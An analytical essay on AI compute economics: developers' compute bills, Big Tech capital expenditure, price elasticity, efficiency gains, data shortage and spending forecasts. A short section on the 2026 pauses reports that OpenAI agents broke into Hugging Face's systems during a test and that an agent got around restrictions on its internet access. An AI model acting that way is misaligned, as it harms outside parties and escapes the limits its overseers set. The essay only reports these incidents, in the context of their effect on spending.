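OpenAI hasn't published accounts like Anthropic's, but its audited statement for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

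Half of $34 billion is $17 billion, which is also about a third of the $50 billion that Brockman gave for 2026 when he said compute spending would triple. The two figures may agree partly by luck, since OpenAI had other suppliers and probably paid Microsoft for more than compute, but $17 billion seems a reasonable estimate of its compute bill for 2025.

If Epoch AI's $9 billion projection was right, R&D took a little over half of that bill. Transformer cites a separate estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users, which also leaves a little over half for R&D. Anthropic's R&D share was at least 52% in the first half of 2025, so the two companies probably divided their compute similarly that year.

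OpenAI's total for 2026 is available, but no breakdown has been published. If R&D still took 54% of that total, it would come to $27 billion, and Astra's final run would make up 2% to 4% of R&D. Epoch AI put all of OpenAI's final runs together at 9.6% of R&D compute spending in 2024. The share may have fallen since, but we can't be sure without the cost of the other 2026 models.

Transformer reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's deals for computing power could lead it to spend more than $1 trillion. Spending that much would take 20 years at the 2026 rate, so the deals make sense only if OpenAI expects its computing bill to keep growing.

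### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy much of the hardware that AI developers use. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their capital expenditure each quarter:

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
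| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | +84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's spending for the quarter is what remains after subtracting the other three from the total, and its January plan is Fitzgerald's estimate.

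The $210 billion equals 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, so they spent about $250 billion that year. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent more than twice that. If they meet their plans for the full year, annual spending will have nearly tripled since 2024, growing about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales and price-performance imply the same growth rate for spending on chips alone.

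The four companies raised their combined spending plans by at least about $80 billion during 2026. Microsoft lowered its plan slightly in October, but it said this was because other companies were late in delivering capacity and did not cite weaker demand.

Capital expenditure is a rough measure of spending on AI hardware. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter, and the rest presumably went mostly to warehouses and deliveries. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, which it expects to last between seven and 40 years. A new data centre can house several generations of chips, so some of this year's spending pays for capacity that will be used long after today's hardware is replaced.

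Capital expenditure and developers' compute bills also overlap. For example, Google buys chips and charges Anthropic for using them. The purchase is part of Google's capital expenditure and the payment is part of Anthropic's compute bill, so adding the two would count the same hardware twice.

The largest training runs use very little of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips in data centres worldwide (cited in Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*). OpenAI used about 100,000 chips, or one in 200, for three or four months to train Astra. Even if each of those chips was worth three average ones, the run used less than half a percent of the world's AI computing capacity for a year. The industry could have stopped enlarging its biggest final runs with almost no direct effect on capital expenditure.

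### Does rising spending settle the question?

Prominent researchers were saying by the end of 2024 that human data had run short, and capital expenditure has nearly tripled since that year. This may suggest that a shortage of data doesn't limit spending on hardware, but it doesn't prove it.

That conclusion would follow only if data had been limiting the developers. If all of Astra's estimated compute had gone to pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI would have needed about 58 trillion tokens, well below the estimated 100 trillion different tokens of useful web text. At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per parameter for sparse models, it would have needed 200 trillion, or two passes over that text. Both amounts look manageable, so the record up to 2026 mostly shows that spending rises when data is still sufficient.

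Delays between ordering and paying weaken the inference further. Anthropic links its recent revenue growth to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports. Much of the compute it paid for in the first half of 2026 would then have been ordered between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025, when talk of a data shortage was only beginning to spread. The contracts it signed in 2026 are better evidence that its managers didn't expect a shortage to make the chips useless, because by then they had heard the argument and seen the results of their own pretraining runs.

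Chip orders are also weaker evidence of outside demand when the seller helps to finance the buyer. Forlini points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it and use its models. Observer reports that Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the partners in a $26 billion private share sale alongside Anthropic's public offering. Some of the money Anthropic spends on hardware will therefore have come from the companies that sell it. Most of its recent revenue growth presumably came from other customers, but these ties make it harder to treat its orders as an independent judgement of what compute is worth.

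The total also doesn't show which use of compute would keep spending up if pretraining stopped growing. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test. If its spending on R&D compute had stayed at $1.20 billion while serving and free access grew as they did, its compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $4.2 billion, still 1.8 times as much as a year earlier. The bill might well have been higher, because customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply and it could have served them with the chips it didn't need for research. But many of those customers came because R&D had improved Claude. The calculation shows that serving could support rising spending for a year or so, but not how long customers would keep buying more from a developer whose models had stopped improving.

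The split between research and serving also looks different outside the frontier developers. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts inference (running trained models) at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. At Anthropic, paying customers and free users took at most about a third of the company's compute. Both figures could be right, because most companies that run AI models don't train large ones. If so, most of the world's AI hardware already does work that needs no new training text, and a data shortage would affect that work only through the quality of the models.

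OpenAI's next large run could provide a better test. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects it to use 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra used, though he gave no date. If the run lasted as long as Astra's on similar chips, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining at that scale would take 115 trillion tokens, slightly more than all the useful web text read once. At Nesov's ratio it would take 400 trillion, the entire stock counting repetition. If a developer had that many chips and still chose a smaller pretraining run for lack of text, its decision would provide the first direct evidence of what happens to the rest of its compute spending.

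## Do efficiency gains cut the hardware bill or raise it?

Developers that run short of text have good reason to look for methods that learn more from each token. Some of these methods, like Kim and colleagues' ensembles, use far more compute. Others save compute. DatologyAI's synthetic data, for example, cut the amount needed for a given result by about 85%. Running a trained model also keeps getting cheaper. These savings shrink the hardware bill if customers want a fixed amount of AI work, so a data shortage could reduce spending indirectly. But they could raise the bill if customers want much more work as it gets cheaper.

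### How much more do people buy when the price falls?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity e stays constant and the price falls by a factor k, buyers take kᵉ times as much and spend k^(e − 1) times as much. For a tenfold fall in price:

| Elasticity | Work bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
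| 0.7 | 5 times as much | half as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the cost falls, and arguments for continued spending often miss how demanding this condition is. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". After a tenfold fall, even eight times as much use would leave spending a fifth lower.

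Customers' spending on AI can also diverge from sellers' spending on chips. If a seller cuts its price by accepting less profit, each task takes as much compute as before, so any extra use requires more chips. If a seller halves the compute per task but keeps its price, use doesn't rise and the chip bill halves. Anthropic took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and still made a loss, so it probably can't cut prices far without becoming more efficient.

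### Epoch AI's case for higher spending

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model that matched or beat Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI argued that such progress would probably raise spending on compute, whereas many commentators concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Epoch AI gave two reasons. A better training method makes a large run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. Cheaper AI can also replace other things that businesses pay for, above all human labour.

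The article explains the second reason using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI as AI gets cheaper. For a product that takes a small share of total spending, this nearly equals the price elasticity. Epoch AI does not estimate the elasticity of substitution and argues only that it is probably above 1.

Historically, spending on computing has risen even as computing became more efficient. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, while spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. In AI, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given pretraining result by about threefold a year, yet spending on compute has risen more than a thousandfold.

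The AI figures show only that efficiency and spending rose together. Spending might have risen faster without the efficiency gains, because investors were also responding to better models and to each other. To measure the elasticity, one would need to know how much compute developers would have bought if algorithms had not improved.

The computing figures also support both sides. After 2000, computers kept getting cheaper, but spending on them fell as a share of GDP. Epoch AI attributes this to most people already having what they needed. For example, a second mobile phone is little use to someone who can only use one at a time. Spending in dollars still grew modestly because the economy grew faster than computing's share of it shrank.

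Epoch AI accepts that AI could follow the same path if it stalls at the level of chatbots. Its case for higher spending depends on AI learning to do most kinds of work. Wages take about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so hardware spending would then have room to grow a hundredfold. A data shortage could stop AI from learning to do that work.

The effect on hardware spending also depends on the type of efficiency gain. V3's new methods should also improve the largest models, which gives developers a reason to build bigger ones. Distillation mostly makes existing abilities available in a smaller model, so it does less to encourage larger training runs.

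### How fast is AI work getting cheaper?

Published estimates of efficiency gains range from less than twofold to more than tenfold a year, largely because they measure different things. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from Roodman's report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

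The decline slows, however. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, costs on the five benchmarks fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. The annual rate of decline therefore went from about 75-fold to less than fivefold.

Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if its tokens are cheap. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little profit to cut, and then divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

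If chips improved 1.49-fold a year over the same period, the hardware cost of a task fell about 4.5-fold, which is less than its price fell. Chip spending would then rise at any elasticity above roughly 0.65 to 0.93, depending on how fast prices fell. The threshold can stay this low only while sellers have profits left to give up.

Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on these benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year. *AI's capability improvements*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether rising costs explain much of the progress. It finds that the length of task models can complete grows just as fast with a cap on what AI may cost relative to a person doing the same task. The post also warns that models may succeed mainly on long tasks that happen to be cheap.

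Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked list prices per token across the whole market and found a much slower decline. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and found that the price of equally capable models fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were better than the old ones at a similar price, and prices adjusted for capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

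The August 2026 version of Zhu's paper also gave a result for the price of a completed task. The November version withdraws it because the data can't show whether that price rose or fell. Each model's token use per task was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and the sample includes only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach each score. Zhu's work therefore doesn't contradict Roodman's.

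The faster prices fall, the more the elasticity matters:

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Spending after a year, elasticity 1.5 | Spending after a year, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | up 29% | down 14% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 2.2 to 3.2 times | down 38% to 50% |
| Roodman, per benchmark score | 13-fold | 3.6 times | down 54% |

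### Is use growing faster than efficiency?

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares growth in token use with efficiency gains. Matsuoka measures demand in memory traffic instead of FLOP because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. The study assumes that traffic per token falls by 30% a year, as developers send easy requests to smaller models and compress the data that chips have to fetch.

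Matsuoka expects hardware capacity to grow about 2.6-fold by 2029 under the plans companies have announced. If token use doubles every year and efficiency gains cut memory traffic per token by 30% a year, total traffic grows 1.4-fold a year, or 2.7-fold over three years, which is enough to keep the new hardware busy. If token use grows only 1.5-fold a year, traffic rises by just 16% in three years and more than half of the capacity stands idle. To fill the capacity, token use must grow 1.6-fold a year if efficiency improves by 15% a year, and 2.4-fold if it improves by 45%.

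These rates would keep the planned hardware in use, but spending might still not rise. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, spending on chips to serve customers rises only if token use grows more than 2.1-fold a year (1.49 ÷ 0.7). The threshold may be higher for agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI hardware to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

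Matsuoka collected several measures of token use:

| Measure | Growth | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google's products | about 7-fold in the year to May 2026 | Google |
| Microsoft's Foundry service | 30% in a quarter, or 2.9-fold a year | Microsoft |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models | 4- to 6-fold a year | platform data |
| China as a whole | 6-fold in eight months | outside trackers |

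The first two figures come from vendors, who have an interest in showing strong demand and tend to publish such figures when they are impressive. The capacity figure also depends on company announcements, and the 30% efficiency gain is Matsuoka's own assumption.

Matsuoka gives further reasons to distrust the growth rates. Google counts the AI summaries it adds to search results whether or not anyone asked for them. Some of OpenRouter's growth comes from customers who previously bought directly from developers, and some Chinese use depends on prices below cost. Agents also read the same material repeatedly, which customers will try to avoid as they learn to control their bills.

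After allowing for all this, Matsuoka estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that underlying growth is two- to threefold a year instead of four- to sevenfold. With 30% efficiency gains and price-performance improving 1.49-fold, the higher range implies that spending on chips for serving grows 1.9- to 3.3-fold a year. The lower range implies a change of between a 6% fall and a 41% rise.

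Dividing growth in use by the fall in price doesn't give a usable elasticity either. If token use grows fivefold a year, Zhu's price index implies an elasticity of about 3.2, while Roodman's implies 0.6. Both calculations also wrongly treat lower prices as the only cause of growth. Use kept growing in the first half of 2026, when Zhu's index was flat, so better models and new kinds of work must have contributed too.

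Matsuoka expects more companies to run free models on their own machines, partly to protect their data. That would hurt cloud companies more than total hardware spending, because somebody still has to buy the machines.

### What would a profit-seeking developer spend?

Hao and Merrill approach the problem from the seller's side. Their imaginary developer has no competitors and gets its training data for free. It chooses the size of its model, the amount of training text and the number of tokens to sell. The model's quality q depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or text:

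q = min(a × Nᵅ, b × Dᵝ).

Here a and b measure how well the training method uses parameters and text. When α and β are about 0.3, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text doubles the quality.

Each customer starts buying when the model is good enough for their work. The parameter γ describes how much more customers will pay as quality improves. At γ = −1, the highest price they will pay rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to that price. When γ is above zero, that price eventually levels off.

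Using figures from Epoch AI's dashboard, Hao and Merrill assume that hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold. They calculate that the most profitable level of training spending can grow at most 4.11-fold a year at γ = 0 and 7.59-fold at γ = −1, although their formula with these inputs gives about 8.6 for the latter. Since training compute has grown fivefold a year, they conclude that the present pace is too fast to be profitable unless γ is below about −0.77, meaning that customers value better models almost in proportion to their quality.

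This compares different units, because the limits are in dollars and the fivefold growth is in compute. Dividing 5 by 1.37 gives growth of about 3.65-fold in dollars, which is under the limit at γ = 0, but that limit is probably too high. For values of γ just below zero, Hao and Merrill's general formula gives a limit of only about 1.4-fold. By that formula, the break-even value moves from −0.77 to about −0.62, so training spending still grows too fast under most of the values they consider.

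The model leaves out competition, and a developer with rivals may have to spend more just to keep its customers. It also assumes that the amount customers will pay never rises more than proportionally with quality. Someone who expects AI to replace most workers would reject that assumption, and so would also reject the limit on spending that depends on it.

If the developer has a fixed amount of text, that amount also determines the best model size, so the training bill falls as hardware gets cheaper.

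A method that doubles the usefulness of each token would double the best model size, and therefore the training bill, while one that doubles the usefulness of each parameter would halve both. According to the paper's abstract, data efficiency lowers the bill, but according to its theorem and discussion, data efficiency raises it. So a developer that responds to a data shortage by learning more from its text has a reason to buy more training hardware, unless the method also lets it use a smaller model.

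Serving works differently. If A is the highest price anyone will pay for a token and c is the cost of the compute to produce it, the developer in this model sells a quantity proportional to A − c. Its serving bill is therefore proportional to

c × (A − c),

which is largest when c is half of A. If the cost of a token falls from 90% of A to 45%, the bill rises 2.75-fold. If it then halves again, the bill falls by 30%. A better model raises A, and the serving bill with it.

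### When a data shortage changes the answer

A shortage of text would hurt hardware spending most if it stopped models from improving. Customers would then have no new abilities to buy, and cheaper computing would mostly reduce the cost of work they already gave to AI. Spending could still rise for a while as more people and companies adopted it. Once most of them had, AI hardware would look much like ordinary computing after 2000.

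If synthetic data and reinforcement learning keep improving the models, efficiency is more likely to raise spending, because developers can put the savings into better models that customers will pay more for. On OpenRouter in May 2026, Anthropic received about 42% of the revenue while processing about 11% of the tokens, according to Matsuoka. Its best models cost $25 to $30 per million output tokens, while a cheap Chinese model cost less than $0.20. Many buyers evidently pay for quality even when far cheaper models are available.

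But the share of OpenRouter's requests going to models priced below $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% in January 2026 to 41% in June. Matsuoka also cites a survey in which about 60% of companies said they were limiting their AI spending. If customers move routine work to small models and don't find enough new work for the large ones, efficiency gains will reduce the hardware they need.

While chips are scarce, efficiency gains needn't reduce chip purchases, even if demand for AI is fairly insensitive to price. A developer that has to turn customers away, as Anthropic did in 2026, can use the saved compute to serve them. This no longer applies once chip supply catches up with demand, because developers then have no unserved customers.

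Efficiency gains are also hard to reverse, as Matsuoka points out, while growth in demand can stop at any time. If growth in token use slowed to 1.5-fold a year and the other rates stayed the same, spending on new chips to serve it would fall by about 30% a year, even though token use was still rising.

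## What else could stop the rise?

Hardware spending could stop rising even if developers still had plenty of text. Buyers might run out of money or lose confidence, which would leave chips unsold and make them cheaper. Suppliers might also be unable to deliver enough chips and power. Chips would then get more expensive, so spending could keep growing even though buyers got little extra compute.

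### Spending more cash than comes in

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its spending on property and equipment. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. A year later it was about negative $45 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Ukrainian site Finance.ua.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Share price after the results |
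|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | down 7% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | down 13% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | down 7% |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | up more than 5% |

The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value in total. Phillips (2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*) reads Meta's fall as a sign that investors are growing wary of spending on data centres. But Alphabet and Amazon had other bad news. Growth in Google's search advertising slowed (Cai and Sriram, 2026, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*), and Amazon's sales forecast for the holiday season was weak (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

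One bad quarter can also be partly due to the timing of payments. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, shows that building up inventory, unpaid customer bills, tax payments and similar items used up $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash. Without them, its free cash flow would have been positive. Amazon recovered from a shortfall of $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*. Its latest twelve-month shortfall is larger, at $42.4 billion.

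The gap will probably widen in 2027. By the *Financial Times*'s count, the four companies spent $207 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter, so their operations must have brought in roughly $180 billion in cash, or $720 billion at an annual rate. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Bank of America expected the same four to spend about $1.2 trillion in 2027. If their operating cash grew by 20%, they would still need nearly $340 billion from savings or other sources.

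Large technology companies have started to raise money from investors. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, and bought back no shares. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta plans to issue $95 billion with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Meta already had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June (Meta, 2026). Oracle, a smaller cloud company, raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its 2026 financial year, according to IT-Online.

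Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares. After a 13% fall, a company has to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. So far, though, investors' doubts haven't changed the companies' plans, and Alphabet said its spending would rise significantly in 2027.

### Contracts that outlast demand

If demand for AI weakened, spending would not fall at once. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports that Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services and has another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not yet started. These total more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, though some may not be for AI hardware.

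Developers are in a similar position. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's commitments are fixed, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, 4% of the $265.6 billion it was bound to pay under its purchase contracts.

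These contracts would delay a fall in spending and might make it steeper when it came. They also depend on the customers paying. Google Cloud has $561 billion of unfulfilled orders, and Anthropic's commitment to Google of at least $114.5 billion presumably accounts for about a fifth of them. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would own the chips and have to find someone else to use them.

### Chips, memory and power

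For now, supply seems to limit purchases more than demand does. The Standard's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports persistent bottlenecks in advanced chips and power for data centres. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking up capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. He has an interest in saying so, but Amazon's cloud sales did grow by 39% in a year.

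A shortage of power or electrical equipment tends to hold spending down. CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* reports Bank of America's estimate that a data centre costs $49 million per megawatt. Servers account for $31.4 million of that, while items such as generators, switchgear and cooling mostly cost between $100,000 and $1.1 million each. A missing generator can therefore delay an investment many times its price. The late deliveries to Microsoft left its third-quarter spending almost $5 billion below what it had expected, though the company will presumably spend most of that later.

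A shortage of memory chips or other server parts can instead raise spending, because buyers bid up the price. TrendForce, a market research company, recently raised its forecast for growth in cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027 from 50% to 60%. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) explains that component costs are raising the price of each server rack. If spending grows by 60% and price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, buyers will get 2.4 times as much new compute as the year before. If more expensive parts cancel out that improvement, they will get only 1.6 times as much.

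Chip factories could become the next limit. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 post *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. AI chip output could therefore grow quickly by displacing other products, as long as suppliers of memory and chip packaging kept up. Once AI has taken that capacity, further growth depends on new factories, which take years to build. Another commenter expected developers to reach this limit around 2028. More spending would then mostly raise prices until the new factories opened.

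### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Developers have increased training compute partly by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by about 40% a year. Longer training contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This can't continue, because a long run ties a developer to old chips and methods. Consider a run that has to finish on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time, but with worse technology. If g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms, a run of T years achieves a result proportional to

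T × e^(−gT),

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median. Its range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the current trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The date may be later if Infobae's unsourced figure of three to four months for GPT-6 Astra's training is right. With 1.4-fold growth from there, training time would not reach nine months until 2029.

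Reaching the limit on training time could raise hardware spending. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4, the computing power of the largest cluster has to grow 3.6-fold a year. Once training time stops growing, the cluster has to grow fivefold a year to keep the same pace. A developer that didn't want to pay for that would have to accept slower growth in training compute.

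### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that money will run short at about the same time as text. Nesov begins with the computing systems on which developers train their largest models:

| Year | System | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
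| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, speed grows 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so developers have to spend more, and the cost of a system grows 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible for 2028. He thought nobody would pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

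If budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves. In this projection, training systems become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. If price-performance then improves 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes 22 years. Developers would also have little new text to train on, and Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning would make up for the shortage.

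The largest training runs have fallen behind this schedule. Astra's training run used about a quarter of the compute Nesov expected to be possible in 2026, and the 400,000-chip run that Jensen Huang expects would roughly catch up. But total spending has grown very fast. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about twice Nesov's estimate of the cost of the whole Abilene system, so a lack of money doesn't explain why the largest run was smaller than he expected.

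The $770 billion system also looks less far-fetched than it did in 2025. It would cost about $130 billion a year, before interest and power, if spread over the six years that Alphabet assumes its servers last. OpenAI's compute budget would reach that amount by 2030 if it grew by 27% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that it is currently tripling each year. But OpenAI would then have to put its whole budget into one system, and its backers would have to find most of the money in advance, which is harder because the companies that build such systems have negative cash flow.

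Nesov expected a slowdown if AI did not achieve a *transformative* commercial success. Anthropic's revenue is now about $68 billion a year. Whether that counts is debatable, but AI is closer to such a success than it was when he wrote.

Even with flat budgets, compute might grow faster than Nesov assumed. One reader suggested 1.56-fold a year, with chip production growing 1.3-fold and the chips improving 1.2-fold. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Chip sellers might also have to accept lower profits. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three years.

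He *assumes* that spending on the largest systems stops rising, for financial reasons, and then works out what happens to compute. The text shortage makes the consequences for AI progress worse, but his limit on spending doesn't depend on it.

### How much would slower compute delay progress?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and the number of experiments depends on compute too. With C for training compute, E for the compute used in experiments and A for algorithms,

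growth in time horizon = s × (growth in C + growth in A), and growth in A = r × growth in E.

The constant s measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and r measures how much research compute improves algorithms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute. If compute then takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

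Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute, becoming about 2.8 times as long for each tenfold increase. The gains levelled off for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the bigger models with too little text for their size. Adjusting for this imbalance raised the share of variation explained by a single slope from 91% to 95%.

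They then used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. In a version with diminishing returns to compute, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

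These dates depend on several strong assumptions. The model assumes AI can't speed up its own development without more chips, and it extrapolates a relationship that Whitfill and colleagues tested on only two families of AI models. They call the OpenAI scenario primarily illustrative, and OpenAI's projections are more than a year old.

Slower progress could reduce spending further. The model takes spending as given, but developers pay for chips with revenue and investment, which both depend partly on better AI models. If a slowdown in compute delayed those AI models by several years, customers would have less reason to buy more. A text shortage could have the same effect through the diminishing returns in the second version.

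### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also stop training on purpose. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

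A longer pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools, the Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported. As of early October, its stated position was that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

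Pauses of this length have little direct effect on hardware spending. Two weeks is 4% of a year, developers still have to pay for their contracts, and they can use many of the idle chips to serve customers. The cloud companies kept to their spending plans when they reported their results in late October. A pause of a year or more would give developers much less reason to sign new contracts, however much text they had, because R&D takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute and probably more than half of OpenAI's.

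### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The published forecasts all show spending rising in 2027, but they count different things. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives TrendForce's figures for nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. Asianet Newsable reports forecasts from the Swiss bank UBS.

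| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Capital expenditure of nine cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | |
| UBS | Total capital expenditure on AI | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Bank of America, August | Capital expenditure of four cloud companies | over $860 billion | about $1.2 trillion | |
| Bank of America, October | Spending on all data centres worldwide | $1 trillion | | $2.1 trillion |

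Bank of America's August figure for 2026 is at least $120 billion above what the four companies plan to spend. The bank may have counted something extra, such as leased equipment, or expected larger budgets than the companies later announced.

UBS and Bank of America start from the same total in 2026, but UBS expects spending to grow 40% in 2027 and only 7% in 2028. Bank of America's October forecast implies average growth of 45% a year over the same two years, then 18% a year until 2030, when spending reaches $2.93 trillion. Even with UBS's 7% growth in spending, buyers would get about 1.6 times as much new compute in 2028 as in 2027 if price-performance kept improving 1.49-fold a year.

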